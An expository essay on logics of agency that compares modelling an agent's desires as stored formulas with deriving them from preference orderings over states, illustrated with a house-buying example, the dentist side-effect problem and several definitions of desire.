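# Desires as formulas and desires as preference orderings in logics of agency, and preferences that have no description

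## States, formulas and two ways to give an agent desires

A logic of agency is a formal language for reasoning about what an agent believes, wants and does, together with mathematical models that determine which sentences are true. Philosophers use these logics to make theories of practical reasoning exact enough to check, and computer scientists use them to specify artificial agents. The logic needs some account of what the agent desires, and there are two main ways to supply one. A modeller can give the agent a set of formulas that it wants to be true, or rank the possible states of the world from worse to better and derive the agent's desires from the ranking.

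Much of this work belongs to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition, which began with the philosopher Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Bratman argued that beliefs and desires are not enough to explain how people with limited time get things done. Someone who merely desires to visit Paris next spring may or may not do anything about it. Once she intends to go, she is committed, so she stops reopening the question and starts choosing a weekend and a train. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig 2015) surveys the attempts to turn this theory into logic. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built intention out of belief, time, action and a kind of preference that already takes account of what the agent believes, and they rather neglected plain desire. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff instead gave belief, desire and intention a separate operator each. Rao and Georgeff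 (1995) describe the three as representing the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. The discussion below is about desire and mostly leaves intention aside.

### Atoms, formulas and states

Alice is looking for a house, and she cares about a low price, high quality and a good neighbourhood. Three atoms are enough to state this example, which comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025). An atom is a basic yes/no feature that the language can express. C means that the house has a low price (it fits her budget), Q that its quality is high, and N that its neighbourhood is good. Formulas are the atoms and anything built from them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). For example, the formula C ∧ ¬N is true of affordable houses in bad neighbourhoods.

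A state, which many logicians call a possible world, is one complete way things could be in a model. For Alice, a state is a kind of house she might end up with. Each of the three atoms is either true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

| State | Low price (C) | High quality (Q) | Good neighbourhood (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | yes | yes | yes |
| s2 | yes | yes | no |
| s3 | yes | no | yes |
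| s4 | yes | no | no |
| s5 | no | yes | yes |
| s6 | no | yes | no |
| s7 | no | no | yes |
| s8 | no | no | no |

An atom is true at a state if the state has that feature. The formula ¬φ is true at a state exactly when φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true there exactly when φ and ψ both are. These clauses are enough because ∨ and → can be defined from ¬ and ∧. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) uses the same clauses. Each of its states contains the set of atoms true there, along with every agent's beliefs. Meyer and colleagues instead assign to each atom the set of worlds where it is true. In Alice's example, the first approach reads the table by rows and the second reads it by columns.

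No two worlds in Alice's model have exactly the same labels. But when a model starts with a set of worlds and uses atoms only to label them, two different worlds can have the same labels, and then no combination of atoms can distinguish them.

Every formula picks out the set of states where it is true. C picks out s1 to s4, C ∧ ¬N picks out s2 and s4, and C ∨ Q picks out s1 to s6. Different formulas can pick out the same set. For example, ¬(C ∧ Q) and ¬C ∨ ¬Q both pick out s3 to s8.

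### Orderings

A preference relation ranks states. We write u ≼ v when v is at least as good as u, though many texts put the better item on the left. The relation must be reflexive, so that every state is at least as good as itself, and transitive, so that u ≼ v and v ≼ w together give u ≼ w. We define strict preference from this relation by saying that v is strictly better than u, written u ≺ v, when u ≼ v holds and v ≼ u does not.

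An ordering is complete if, for any two states, at least one is at least as good as the other. Otherwise it is partial, in the loose sense used here. (In the stricter sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a partial order also excludes ties between different items.) Alice can therefore lack a strict preference between two houses, u and v, in two ways. She is indifferent between them if u ≼ v and v ≼ u, and they are incomparable for her if neither holds.

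Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, because in both cases Alice has no preference to act on. The difference appears when one of the houses improves. Suppose the house in s4 is only affordable, the house in s6 is only high quality, and Alice strictly prefers neither state to the other. Suppose also that she strictly prefers s3, where the affordable house is in a good neighbourhood, to s4. If she is indifferent between s4 and s6, then by transitivity she must also strictly prefer s3 to s6. If she finds s4 and s6 incomparable, this doesn't follow, and she may still be unable to say whether an affordable house in a good neighbourhood is better than a high-quality one.

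Gaps of this kind need not be a defect. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences points out that a person who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Some gaps would close if she thought harder. She could close others in several ways, and nothing determines which. Some may never close. In the entry's example, a person cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids in Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

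Transitivity is also a substantive assumption. Suppose a drinker is given a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one grain more than the cup before. If she cannot taste a single grain, she will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last, which a transitive relation does not allow. The best-known argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. After three swaps she has the stamp she began with and thirty cents less. This is an argument against cycles of strict preference, but it is much weaker against the coffee drinker, who has no such cycle. One can reply that the drinker's sense of taste is limited and that an idealised agent's would not be. For the agents discussed here, transitivity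 is part of the definition.

### Alice's desires, written down twice

The first way to record what Alice wants is to list formulas, with the most important first: C, Q, N. The second is to rank the eight states. Reading the table from the bottom up gives such a ranking: s8 ≺ s7 ≺ s6 ≺ s5 ≺ s4 ≺ s3 ≺ s2 ≺ s1.

This ranking fits the list if the houses are compared by a rule like alphabetical order, first on price, then on quality if they tie on price, and then on neighbourhood if they still tie. Of two affordable houses of poor quality, Alice prefers the one in a good neighbourhood (s3) to the one in a bad neighbourhood (s4). She also prefers s4, whose only merit is its price, to s5, which has everything except the price. Someone with the same three wishes could prefer s5 to s4. The list C, Q, N therefore ranks the houses only when combined with an order of importance and a rule of comparison,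 and other rules produce other rankings.

Going from the ranking back to desires also requires choosing a definition of desire, and nothing in the ranking favours either of the following two. Under the first, Alice desires something if every state with it is better than every state without it. By the table's ranking, she then desires C but not Q, since s3 lacks high quality but ranks above s5, which has it. The second definition compares only houses alike in price and neighbourhood. The high-quality house then always ranks higher (s1 over s3, s2 over s4, s5 over s7, s6 over s8), so Alice does desire Q.

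### What the model takes as given

Both treatments have formulas for desires. Nearly every logic of agency, whatever its models look like, contains some formula read as "the agent desires φ", because otherwise one could not reason about desires in it. The treatments differ in what a modeller has to write down before any such formula has a truth value. A syntactic treatment requires the agent's formulas, while a preference-based treatment requires a relation on states.

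The framework of de Lima and colleagues is syntactic, although its operators for being attracted to φ and repelled by φ are evaluated using sets of states, as is usual in modal logic. The modeller supplies the formulas that the agent desires, and computes from them which states attract the agent. A state attracts the agent if at least one of these formulas is true there, and the agent is "completely attracted" to φ if every state where φ is true attracts it. For example, if Alice desires the formulas C, Q and N, every state except s8 attracts her. She is therefore completely attracted to C ∧ Q, although C ∧ Q is not one of the formulas the modeller supplied.

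Rao and Georgeff's logic belongs with the preference orderings. It has an operator GOAL, which they later replaced with one for desire. GOAL(φ) is true when φ holds in all the worlds that a certain relation picks out as the agent's goals. This relation selects worlds without ranking them, so it is cruder than an ordering. But like an ordering, it is a relation on worlds that the modeller supplies directly, and the model contains no list of formulas. De Lima and colleagues call models built on such relations "extensional" and those built on belief bases or ranked lists of formulas "syntactic". They think both approaches belong in one logical framework, a view also found in earlier work on ranked lists.

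### An older meaning of "syntactic"

The word "syntactic" has another meaning in the history of preference logic, and the two are easily confused. The first complete systems appeared in Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Halldén and von Wright studied sentences of the form p > q, "p is better than q", where p and q are formulas. Their approach was syntactic in that they worked without models, asking only which principles such sentences obey.

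Halldén stated postulates for "better than" in the style of an axiom system. If p is better than q, then q is not better than p. If p is better than q and q is better than r, then p is better than r. A less obvious postulate deals with the fact that two formulas, unlike two states, can both be true. A person who prefers having a dog to having a cat could have both, and it is not clear what her preference then amounts to. In the first of his two theories, Halldén answers that p is better than q exactly when p without q is better than q without p.

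Von Wright kept these three principles and added two more. One of them, amplification, requires a preference for p over q to hold whether any third feature r is present in both cases or absent from both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference logic, the result is a technique for deciding whether a statement about preferences is a logical truth. He did not present it as an axiom system. For example, suppose that for Alice C > ¬C and N > ¬N. The technique can test whether it follows that C > ¬N, meaning that a low price is better than a bad neighbourhood.

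1. By Halldén's principle about overlapping formulas, C > ¬N comes to the same thing as (C ∧ N) > (¬C ∧ ¬N).
2. Amplifying C > ¬C by the presence of N gives (C ∧ N) > (¬C ∧ N).
3. Amplifying N > ¬N by the absence of C gives (¬C ∧ N) > (¬C ∧ ¬N).
4. Transitivity joins the last two, and the answer is yes.

No states or rankings enter into this. Nicholas Rescher supplied the first models for preference logic a few years later, and they assigned numbers to formulas. (Von Wright also separated preferences that rest on reasons from those that do not, a distinction with a long later career.)

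So a logic that is syntactic in the older sense contains principles meant to hold for anyone's preferences, not the desires of a particular person. In a syntactic treatment in the newer sense, the formulas are one agent's desires, which may differ from another agent's. From here on, "syntactic" has only the newer sense.

### Two questions

One might doubt that formulas can give every ordering, because Alice can rank the three atoms C, Q and N by importance in only six ways, while there are 40,320 ways to rank eight states without ties. Her list may also contain compound formulas such as C ∧ ¬N, which allow many more orderings. But compound formulas do not obviously help in a model where two states agree on every atom and the agent still prefers one to the other.

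The two treatments differ in size and in what they can record. Rankings grow quickly because each new atom doubles the number of states. De Lima and colleagues calculate that a card game in which four players hold five cards each from a set of fifty needs about 5.5 × 10²³ states, far too many to write out one by one. Lists of formulas are usually much shorter, but they can record differences that a ranking of states cannot. Alice's list might contain ¬(C ∧ Q) and lack ¬C ∨ ¬Q, though the two formulas are true at the same six states. Whether a model of her desires should record that difference depends on whether one regards it as a fact about Alice or as an accident of how somebody wrote her wishes down.

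## Desires as formulas that the agent holds

A desire base is a set of formulas that an agent wants to be true. The agent explicitly desires φ if and only if φ is in this set. If Alice's desire base is {C, Q, N}, she explicitly desires only a low price, high quality and a good neighbourhood.

She does not explicitly desire C ∧ Q, a house that is both affordable and well built, because that formula is not in the set. She does not explicitly desire C ∨ Q either, although every affordable house satisfies it. In logical terms, a desire base need not be closed under conjunction or logical consequence. It need not even be closed under equivalence, so it can contain ¬(C ∧ Q) and lack ¬C ∨ ¬Q. In *Why Bother With Syntax?*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018) gives a reason to distinguish equivalent formulas, which is that someone may not notice the equivalence and may react to them differently.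 Halpern is writing about knowledge, but the reason applies equally to desire.

A desire base can also contain a formula and its negation. Suppose Alice wants a house within her budget because she is short of money, and also wants one beyond her budget because it would impress her brother. Her base then contains C and ¬C. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, but being a member of a set is not a kind of inference, so the two formulas sit in the base without adding anything to it. (Whether the conflict makes some houses incomparable for her depends on the rule used to compare them.)

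A modeller who finds explicit desire too narrow can also define implicit desire, for instance by counting every logical consequence of the base as implicitly desired. Alice then implicitly desires C ∧ Q, which seems right. But she also implicitly desires a house that is either affordable or damp, which seems odd, and if her base contains both C and ¬C, she implicitly desires everything. The two notions are therefore worth keeping separate.

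### Lorini's belief bases

The logician Emiliano Lorini developed a semantics for belief based on the formulas that agents store, and he and his collaborators later extended it to desire. In *Graded Distributed Belief*, Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) contrast it with the usual approach, in which a modeller lists the possible worlds and then specifies, for each world, which others the agent considers possible there. Lorini's semantics computes both the worlds and these relations between them from the stored formulas.

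The construction starts with a small language for those formulas, built from atoms, ¬, ∧ and △, where △α means that the agent explicitly believes α. With several agents, each has its own △. Because △α is itself a formula that an agent can store, Alice can have beliefs about what the seller believes.

A state includes each agent's belief base as well as the true atoms, so △α is true at a state exactly when α is in the agent's belief base there. Two states can therefore have the same facts about the house but differ in what Alice believes about it.

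At a state S, Alice considers a state S′ possible exactly when every formula in her belief base at S is true at S′. She implicitly believes φ if φ is true at all the states she considers possible. Suppose her belief base contains C (the house is affordable) and C → ¬N (if the house is affordable, then the neighbourhood is bad). Every state that satisfies both formulas also satisfies ¬N, so she implicitly believes ¬N. She does not explicitly believe ¬N, because it isn't in her belief base, and she may never have drawn the conclusion.

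De Lima and colleagues obtain desires from the same belief bases. They introduce special atoms, here called good and bad, that stand for a reward and a punishment. Alice's appetitive desire base contains every formula α for which she explicitly believes α → good, and her aversive desire base contains every α for which she explicitly believes α → bad. Suppose her belief base contains C → good, Q → good, N → good and D → bad, where D means that the house is damp. Her appetitive desire base is then {C, Q, N} and her aversive one is {D}.

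Since the definition concerns explicit belief, it matters exactly which formulas Alice has stored. Let H mean that she can afford holidays. If she has stored C → H and H → good, she implicitly believes that an affordable house brings a reward, because the two formulas imply C → good. But C enters her appetitive desire base only when she stores C → good itself. This seems a fair description of someone who has not yet seen why an affordable house would suit her.

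Conflicting desires have a slightly surprising effect. If Alice has stored both C → good and ¬C → good, then good is true at every state she considers possible, because each state satisfies either C or ¬C. She therefore implicitly believes that she will be rewarded whatever the price, and her beliefs remain consistent. The result looks more natural in the mixed case, where every affordable damp house both attracts and repels her, so she is completely attracted to C ∧ D and completely repelled by it. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (De Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of their work, combines operators of this kind to represent ambivalence, indifference and preference.

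Storing punishments separately from rewards lets us distinguish being repelled by damp from being attracted by dryness. If Alice has stored D → bad, damp houses repel her, but dry ones need not attract her. If she has stored ¬D → good, dry houses attract her and damp ones just don't attract her. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) draws the same distinction in Non-Axiomatic Logic, a system that bases truth values on evidence. A goal in this logic is an event that implies a "desired state", a dummy statement that sums up the system's current desires. An earlier version of the theory treated avoiding G as having the goal ¬G. The revised version represents avoidance separately, as an anti-goal with its own measure of aversion.

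Agents can also have desires about minds. Alice may want the seller to believe that she is in no hurry, and she can store this desire as an implication from "the seller explicitly believes that Alice is in no hurry" to good. Game theorists have studied such desires in psychological games, which *Language-based Games* (2013) describes as games in which preferences depend on what the players believe as well as on what they do.

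The philosophical drawback of this construction is that it makes desire a kind of belief. An agent that explicitly believes that exercise brings a reward thereby explicitly desires exercise. This may be a harmless convention about where an artificial agent's program stores its goals. It is much less convincing as a claim about people, since many of us believe that exercise would be rewarding but have no desire to do it.

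Lorini and Rozplokhas have since extended the semantics by giving each stored belief a numerical strength. The implausibility of a state is the total strength of the stored beliefs that are false there, and an agent believes φ to degree k if φ is true at every state whose implausibility is at most k. Suppose Alice believes C with strength 3 and Q with strength 1. An affordable house of poor quality has implausibility 1, and every house beyond her budget has implausibility 3 or more. She therefore believes C to degree 2 and no higher.

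The same numbers measure disagreement in a group. If Ann believes with strength 3 that a research proposal is innovative, and Cath believes with strength 2 that it is not, making their beliefs consistent means discarding a belief of strength at least 2. A modeller could measure the conflict between Alice's C and ¬C in this way, but Lorini and Rozplokhas apply the method only to belief. Applying it to desire would take some care, because a strength of 3 attached to C → good would record how firmly Alice believes that a low price brings a reward, not how large the reward is.

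### Goal operators and the dentist

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, as in Rao and Georgeff's, the agent has φ as a goal if φ is true at every state in a chosen set. Goals therefore behave quite differently from members of a desire base, because if φ is true at every chosen state, so is anything that follows from φ, including anything equivalent to it. An agent with the goal C therefore also has the goal "affordable or damp". It cannot have both C and ¬C as goals if there is at least one chosen state, which Rao and Georgeff require.

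Cohen and Levesque also require preferences to be realistic. As Meyer and colleagues present the theory, an agent chooses only among states compatible with its beliefs. Whatever the agent believes is true at all these states, and therefore at all the chosen ones, so the agent "prefers" it. If Alice is convinced that it is raining, she prefers that it is raining, although she may also prefer that it stop later.

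A well-known example shows the problem most clearly. Someone with a bad tooth wants the dentist to fill it and believes that a filling always hurts, but she doesn't want the pain. Let F mean that the dentist fills the tooth and P that the patient is in pain. At every state compatible with her beliefs, if F comes true then so does P. Her chosen states are all compatible with her beliefs, and F comes true at some point in each of them. So P does too, and under this operator she has a preference for pain.

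Wanting the filling and accepting the pain have different effects on what she does, even if she accepts the pain as part of a package and "prefers" is only a technical word. If the dentist is away, she looks for another one. If the dentist offers an anaesthetic, she takes it and doesn't look for another source of pain. A theory of practical reasoning has to allow for this difference.

Cohen and Levesque try to do so in their definition of intention, which has three stages:

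1. An agent has an achievement goal that φ if it prefers that φ will be true at some time and believes that φ is false now.
2. The goal is persistent if the agent keeps it until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true. (The original definition also allows other reasons for giving up.)
3. The agent intends φ if it has φ as a persistent goal and believes that it can bring φ about by an action of its own.

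Our patient may well have pain as an achievement goal, since she prefers a future that contains it and is not in pain now. Suppose she hears about the anaesthetic on the way to the dentist and stops preferring a future with pain, although she is not yet in pain and has not concluded that she never will be. Her goal of pain was therefore not persistent, and she never intended it. This is why intending φ and believing that φ brings about ψ do not, in general, commit the agent to intending ψ.

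But this defence works only if she changes her mind. Suppose nobody mentions an anaesthetic, and even in the dentist's chair she still believes that the filling will hurt. Then pain remains an achievement goal until she feels it, and she believes that she can bring it about by going to the dentist. Her case satisfies all three stages, so she intends to be in pain by the definition as Meyer and colleagues give it. Whether she intends this should not depend on whether she hears about an anaesthetic.

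A more direct remedy is to loosen the tie between chosen states and beliefs. Meyer and colleagues describe David Sadek's proposal that the chosen states only have to overlap with the believed ones. The patient's chosen states can then include some in which fillings are painless, and she no longer prefers pain. Rao and Georgeff's worlds are branching trees of possible futures. In the version of their logic where agents believe that their goals are possible, for each world compatible with the agent's beliefs there must be a goal world that contains no additional futures. There may also be other goal worlds in which fillings are painless. Under both remedies, agents still want the purely logical consequences of what they want, so the patient who wants a filling still wants "a filling or an earthquake".

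Su and colleagues changed the kind of model instead. They used neighbourhood structures, which in general assign to each state a collection of sets of states. The agent prefers φ if the set of states where φ is true belongs to the collection. The patient's collection can contain the set for F without the set for P, so the patient can prefer F without preferring its side effect P. Meyer and colleagues note a drawback, which is that preferring φ ∧ ψ no longer implies preferring φ and preferring ψ. The collection is close to a desire base, with sets of states in place of formulas. The main remaining difference is that an agent who prefers a formula must also prefer every equivalent formula.

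A desire base mostly solves this problem. The patient's appetitive desire base contains F (her tooth is filled), her aversive one contains P (she is in pain), and her belief base contains F → P. No rule makes P something she wants. She is completely attracted to F ∧ P and completely repelled by it, which seems to describe a visit to the dentist accurately. She is not completely attracted to P alone, because P is also true when she has an ordinary toothache, and nothing attracts her in that state.

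Even here, the result depends on which operator is used. If the model contains no toothaches and fillings are its only source of pain, every painful state includes a filling. Since every state with a filling attracts her, she is completely attracted to pain after all. Only explicit desire avoids this result, because it does not depend on which states the model contains.

### What the formulas are good for

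Formulas also have practical advantages, because a program can store a finite list of them and a person can read it. *POSIM* (2026), a simulation of how opinion spreads on social media, uses ordinary sentences in place of formulas. At each time step, a language model receives a simulated user's beliefs and what the user has just seen, and it produces a list of motivations. Each motivation is a sentence with one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". A researcher can read the list to see what the user is supposed to want.

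A stored desire can also be linked to the beliefs behind it and the intentions that follow from it. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) defines a vocabulary for such links, in which beliefs motivate desires and intentions fulfil them. One can follow these links to reconstruct how the agent reached its decision. We do roughly the same when we ask people for their reasons. If someone asks Alice why she is viewing a house in a bad neighbourhood, "because it's cheap" is a good answer. A ranking of houses would not include that reason, though one can often infer it from the ranking. The stored links are useful only if the agent's choices depend on them, since a program could print good reasons and act on something else.

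Communicating a desire as a formula also requires both agents to interpret its atoms the same way. Alice can send her estate agent the formula C ∧ N, which is much shorter than a ranking of every house in town. But Halpern notes that people often interpret the same words differently, so what one person calls red may not be red to another. Formally, each agent then has its own assignment of sets of states to atoms. If the estate agent's idea of a good neighbourhood differs from Alice's, the estate agent will use her formula to select the wrong houses.

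The choice of formula can matter even when two formulas are nearly equivalent. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more. Anyone who achieves one will more or less achieve the other, but cooking more may be easier to plan for, because it is easier to think of one dish to make than of all the restaurants to avoid.

Abel, a computer scientist, and Ho, a psychologist, do not take this to be an argument against orderings. They treat a goal as a piece of syntax whose meaning is a preference ordering over ways of acting, and they speculate that any account of goals related to experience can be expressed as a preference relation. If they are right, the choice of formula adds nothing to what the agent ultimately prefers, though it could still make a large difference when the agent has little time to decide.

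Judging by these examples, I think the strongest argument for formulas concerns situations that the modeller had not yet considered.

Halpern observes that a formula such as "agent 1 is rational" can pick out different sets of states in two models and still express the same notion in both. From the sets alone, we cannot tell which set in one model corresponds to a given set in the other. His examples are about knowledge and rationality, but the same point applies to desires.

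Suppose Alice discovers that some houses have gardens, and the modeller adds an atom G. The eight states become sixteen. The formula C picked out four states and now picks out eight, with no change to Alice's desire base. The old ranking covers only the original eight states. One could extend it by giving each new state the rank of the old state it came from, but matching new states to old ones requires the atoms. A ranking given by a general rule, such as "cheaper is better", would also carry over, because the rule is a description.

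Only what Alice already wanted carries over. Her desire base has no formula about gardens, so it gives her no reason to care about them, even if she would love one.

Formulas are also useful when a situation is only partly known. *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) criticises the habit of choosing one "natural" model for a verbal description and then treating that model as the definition of the situation. The alternative is to keep the description and consider all the models that fit it. Similarly, someone who knows only that Alice wants a low price can write down C without inventing her views on neighbourhoods to complete a ranking.

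### What a bare list leaves open

The main weakness of a desire base is that it doesn't settle what the agent should do when she cannot have everything in it. The dentist's patient wants a filling and wants to avoid pain, but her two desire bases don't determine whether she should go. The test for attraction doesn't help with Alice's choice either, because the house with all three merits (s1) and the house that is only affordable (s4) both pass it.

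Labels like those in *POSIM* are a partial answer. They rank a "high" motivation above a "medium" one, but do not determine whether it outweighs two medium ones together. Assigning numbers to desires and adding them up would settle this, but only by assuming that each desire contributes the same amount whatever else is true. That assumption may fail, since Alice may care about the neighbourhood only if she can afford to stay in it.

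The players in *Language-based Games* have utilities for whole situations, as described in a chosen language, so their preferences can take account of such combinations. These utilities settle every trade-off, but the modeller has to supply a number for each situation, and those numbers already rank the situations from worse to better.

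## Desires derived from an ordering of states

Planning programs usually start from a list of goals. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argue that such a list is not enough for choosing actions. Numerical utilities are enough, but they lack many of the computational advantages of goals. Wellman and Doyle therefore keep the goals and define them in terms of the agent's preferences. The modeller first ranks the states and then derives the agent's desires from the ranking.

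A ranking compares single states, but a desire for a low price concerns many states at once. There are several ways to derive desires from a ranking, and they give different answers about what Alice wants.

### Preference models

A preference model consists of a set of states, a preference relation ≼ on them, and an assignment of atoms to states. The states in Alice's model are the eight kinds of house, ranked as before from s8 (worst) to s1 (best).

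In *Everything else being equal*, van Benthem, Roy and Girard (2007) add three operators to the language, so that formulas can describe the ranking itself:

- ⟨≼⟩φ is true at a state u if φ is true at some state v with u ≼ v, meaning a state at least as good as u.
- ⟨≺⟩φ is true at u if φ is true at some state v with u ≺ v, meaning a strictly better state.
- Eφ is true if φ is true at some state, wherever that state comes in the ranking.

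Aφ abbreviates ¬E¬φ, which is true if φ holds at every state, and ⊤ stands for a formula that is true everywhere, such as C ∨ ¬C.

Suppose Alice is at s5, with a well-built house in a good neighbourhood that she can't afford. The formula ⟨≺⟩(C ∧ ¬Q ∧ ¬N) is true there because she would prefer the house in s4, which is affordable but neither well built nor in a good neighbourhood. The same formula is false at s3. The formula ⟨≺⟩⊤ means that some state is better than the current one, and in Alice's model it is false only at s1.

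The logic has a separate operator ⟨≺⟩ because ⟨≺⟩ cannot be defined from ⟨≼⟩ and E, even though we defined strict preference from ≼. Two models show this. One model has a single state, the other has two states, one strictly better than the other, and the same atoms are true at all three states. Any formula whose only modal operators are ⟨≼⟩ and E has the same truth value at all three, because these operators lead only to states with the same atoms. But ⟨≺⟩⊤ is true at the worse state of the second model and false at the only state of the first. Axioms connect ⟨≺⟩ to ⟨≼⟩, and one of them covers ties. If φ is true at a state s and ψ is true at some state at least as good as s, then either ψ is true at a state strictly better than s, or ψ is true at a state t at least as good as s, and φ is true at some state at least as good as t.

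### Comparing sets of states

None of this settles whether Alice prefers a low price to high quality. C is true in s1 to s4, and Q is true in s1, s2, s5 and s6. We know how she ranks any two of these houses, but we have no rule for ranking the two sets. Logicians call this the lifting problem, because a relation on states has to be lifted to sets of states.

The entry on preference logic in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several rules that use only the quantifiers "every" (∀) and "some" (∃). Two of them matter most here:

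- By the ∀∀ rule, φ is better than ψ if every φ-state is strictly better than every ψ-state.
- By the ∀∃ rule, φ is at least as good as ψ if for every ψ-state there is some φ-state at least as good.

Van Benthem, van Otterloo and Roy (2005), in *Preference logic, conditionals and solution concepts in games*, illustrate the difference with someone who prefers a raise to honours. She may mean that for every honour, some raise is at least as good, or that any raise, however small, is better than any honour, however great.

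When the ranking is complete and has finitely many states, the ∀∃ rule amounts to comparing the best φ-state with the best ψ-state. Lorini, whose belief bases supplied desires in the syntactic treatment, has also developed a logic based on orderings, and he calls this the optimistic view in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021). On the pessimistic view, from the same paper, φ is at least as good as ψ if for every φ-state there is some ψ-state that is no better, so the comparison depends on the worst states.

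These rules give three different answers for Alice. Under the ∀∀ rule, she prefers neither C to Q nor Q to C, because s1 belongs to both sets and cannot be better than itself. Under the optimistic rule, C and Q tie because s1 is the best state in each set. Under the pessimistic rule, she prefers C because the worst affordable house (s4) ranks above the worst high-quality one (s6). Halldén deals with the overlap by comparing C ∧ ¬Q with Q ∧ ¬C. Both s3 and s4 rank above both s5 and s6, so she then prefers a low price under all three rules.

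The choice of rule also affects whether the language can express the comparison. The ∀∃ comparison is A(ψ → ⟨≼⟩φ), but no formula with these operators expresses the ∀∀ comparison in every model. In a model with just one p-state and one strictly better q-state, every q-state is better than every p-state. If we add a second copy of this model and leave states from different copies incomparable, every formula has the same truth value at a copy as at the original, but the q-state in one copy is not better than the p-state in the other. This cannot happen if the ordering is complete, and van Benthem and colleagues show that the ∀∀ comparison is then definable.

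### Four definitions of desire

A desire for φ need not involve a second formula ψ, because one can compare φ with its own negation. Four definitions of this general kind follow.

- Alice has a best-state desire for φ if φ is true at all the best states.
- She desires φ in Lorini's sense if φ is false at all the least desirable states.
- She strongly desires φ, also in Lorini's sense, if every φ-state is strictly better than every ¬φ-state.
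- She has a ceteris paribus desire for φ if, of two states that differ over φ and agree in everything irrelevant to φ, the φ-state is always at least as good.

The last definition comes from *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991). "Ceteris paribus" means "other things being equal". The table shows how all four definitions apply to Alice's ranking.

| Formula | True at | Best-state | Lorini's desire | Strong | Ceteris paribus |
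|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | s1, s2, s3, s4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Q | s1, s2, s5, s6 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C ∧ ¬Q | s3, s4 | no | yes | no | no |
| (Q ∧ N) ∨ (¬Q ∧ ¬N) | s1, s4, s5, s8 | yes | no | no | no |

We have already seen why Alice strongly desires C but not Q, and why she has a ceteris paribus desire for Q. She desires C ∧ ¬Q in Lorini's sense because s3 and s4 are both better than s8, the worst state. This seems wrong, since she would always rather have the quality as well. The last formula is true when quality and neighbourhood are both good or both bad. Alice has a best-state desire for it only because it is true at s1, the best state, even though it is also true at s8.

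Lorini's two definitions belong to his Dynamic Logic of Cognitive Attitudes. Its models give each agent one ranking of states by plausibility and another by desirability. An agent ranks only the states it cannot rule out, called its information set, and can compare any two of them. Each state has a name, which is a formula true there and nowhere else. The language describes attitudes by "programs", which are instructions for moving between states. For strong desire, the program starts at any state in the information set, checks that φ is true there, and moves to any state at least as desirable. Alice strongly desires φ if φ is true at every state the program can reach. So strong desires correspond to the places where one can cut the ranking in two. With eight states and no ties there are seven such cuts, and C is the one between s4 and s5.

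To specify which features are irrelevant to φ, Doyle and colleagues define the support of φ as the smallest set of atoms that determines whether φ is true. The support of Q contains only Q, so testing a desire for Q means holding price and neighbourhood fixed. If support were defined as the atoms that appear in a formula, equivalent formulas could have different supports. For example, Q is equivalent to (Q ∧ C) ∨ (Q ∧ ¬C), which also mentions price. If price could vary in the comparison, Alice would desire the longer formula only if s5 were at least as good as s3. It is not, so she would desire Q without desiring its equivalent.

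People also use "ceteris paribus" to mean "other things being normal". Alice may normally prefer a house near a school but make an exception for a school that is about to close. Van Benthem and colleagues separate this meaning from "other things being equal". For the "equal" reading, they divide the states into classes that agree on the other things and compare states only within a class. The "normal" reading allows exceptions and needs a different kind of logic.

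### Equivalent formulas and impossible desires

Under all four definitions, an agent that desires φ also desires every formula equivalent to φ. This is immediate for the first three, which depend only on the states where φ is true. For the fourth, it follows from the definition of support, and Doyle and colleagues prove it as a theorem.

When desires are derived from an ordering of states, logically equivalent formulas are desired alike, and many logicians regard this as an advantage. Dirk van Dalen studied models in which equivalent formulas can differ in value and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called them "irrational semantics". In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg consider storing desires as an explicit set of formulas. They count it as a problem that the set might contain φ ∧ ψ without ψ ∧ φ, though they add that constraints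 on the set could prevent this. It is hard to see what Alice could mean by wanting a cheap, well-built house but not a well-built, cheap one. Treating equivalent formulas alike is less convincing as a description of people when the formulas are longer, but it remains reasonable for an idealised agent.

Formulas that are always true or always false are also a problem. Everyone has a best-state desire for ⊤. Everyone desires C ∧ ¬C in Lorini's sense, because it is true at no state and therefore at no least desirable one. By the other two definitions, everyone desires both. Doyle and colleagues define a strict desire, which requires at least one of the comparisons to be strict, so neither kind of formula qualifies. Strict desire also excludes cases of indifference. If Alice doesn't care about the colour of the front door, she has a ceteris paribus desire for a red door and another for a door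 that isn't red, but neither is strict. Dignum and colleagues say that trivially true goals are unintuitive but do the theory little harm. That seems right, since nobody has to do anything to achieve them.

Real conflict between desires is harder to represent. Alice's desire base could contain both C and ¬C. In Lorini's sense she can desire both only if there is no least desirable state, since such a state would have to satisfy one formula or the other. His logic allows for this. For example, each extra pound of debt might make things worse for a debtor, without limit. No state is then the worst, so he desires every formula, including ⊤. This is a poor model of ambivalence, and it cannot arise with finitely many states. The other definitions don't help much. If there is a best state, Alice cannot have best-state desires for both C and ¬C. She cannot strongly desire both if both are possible,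 and she can have both as ceteris paribus desires only if price makes no difference to her when all else is equal.

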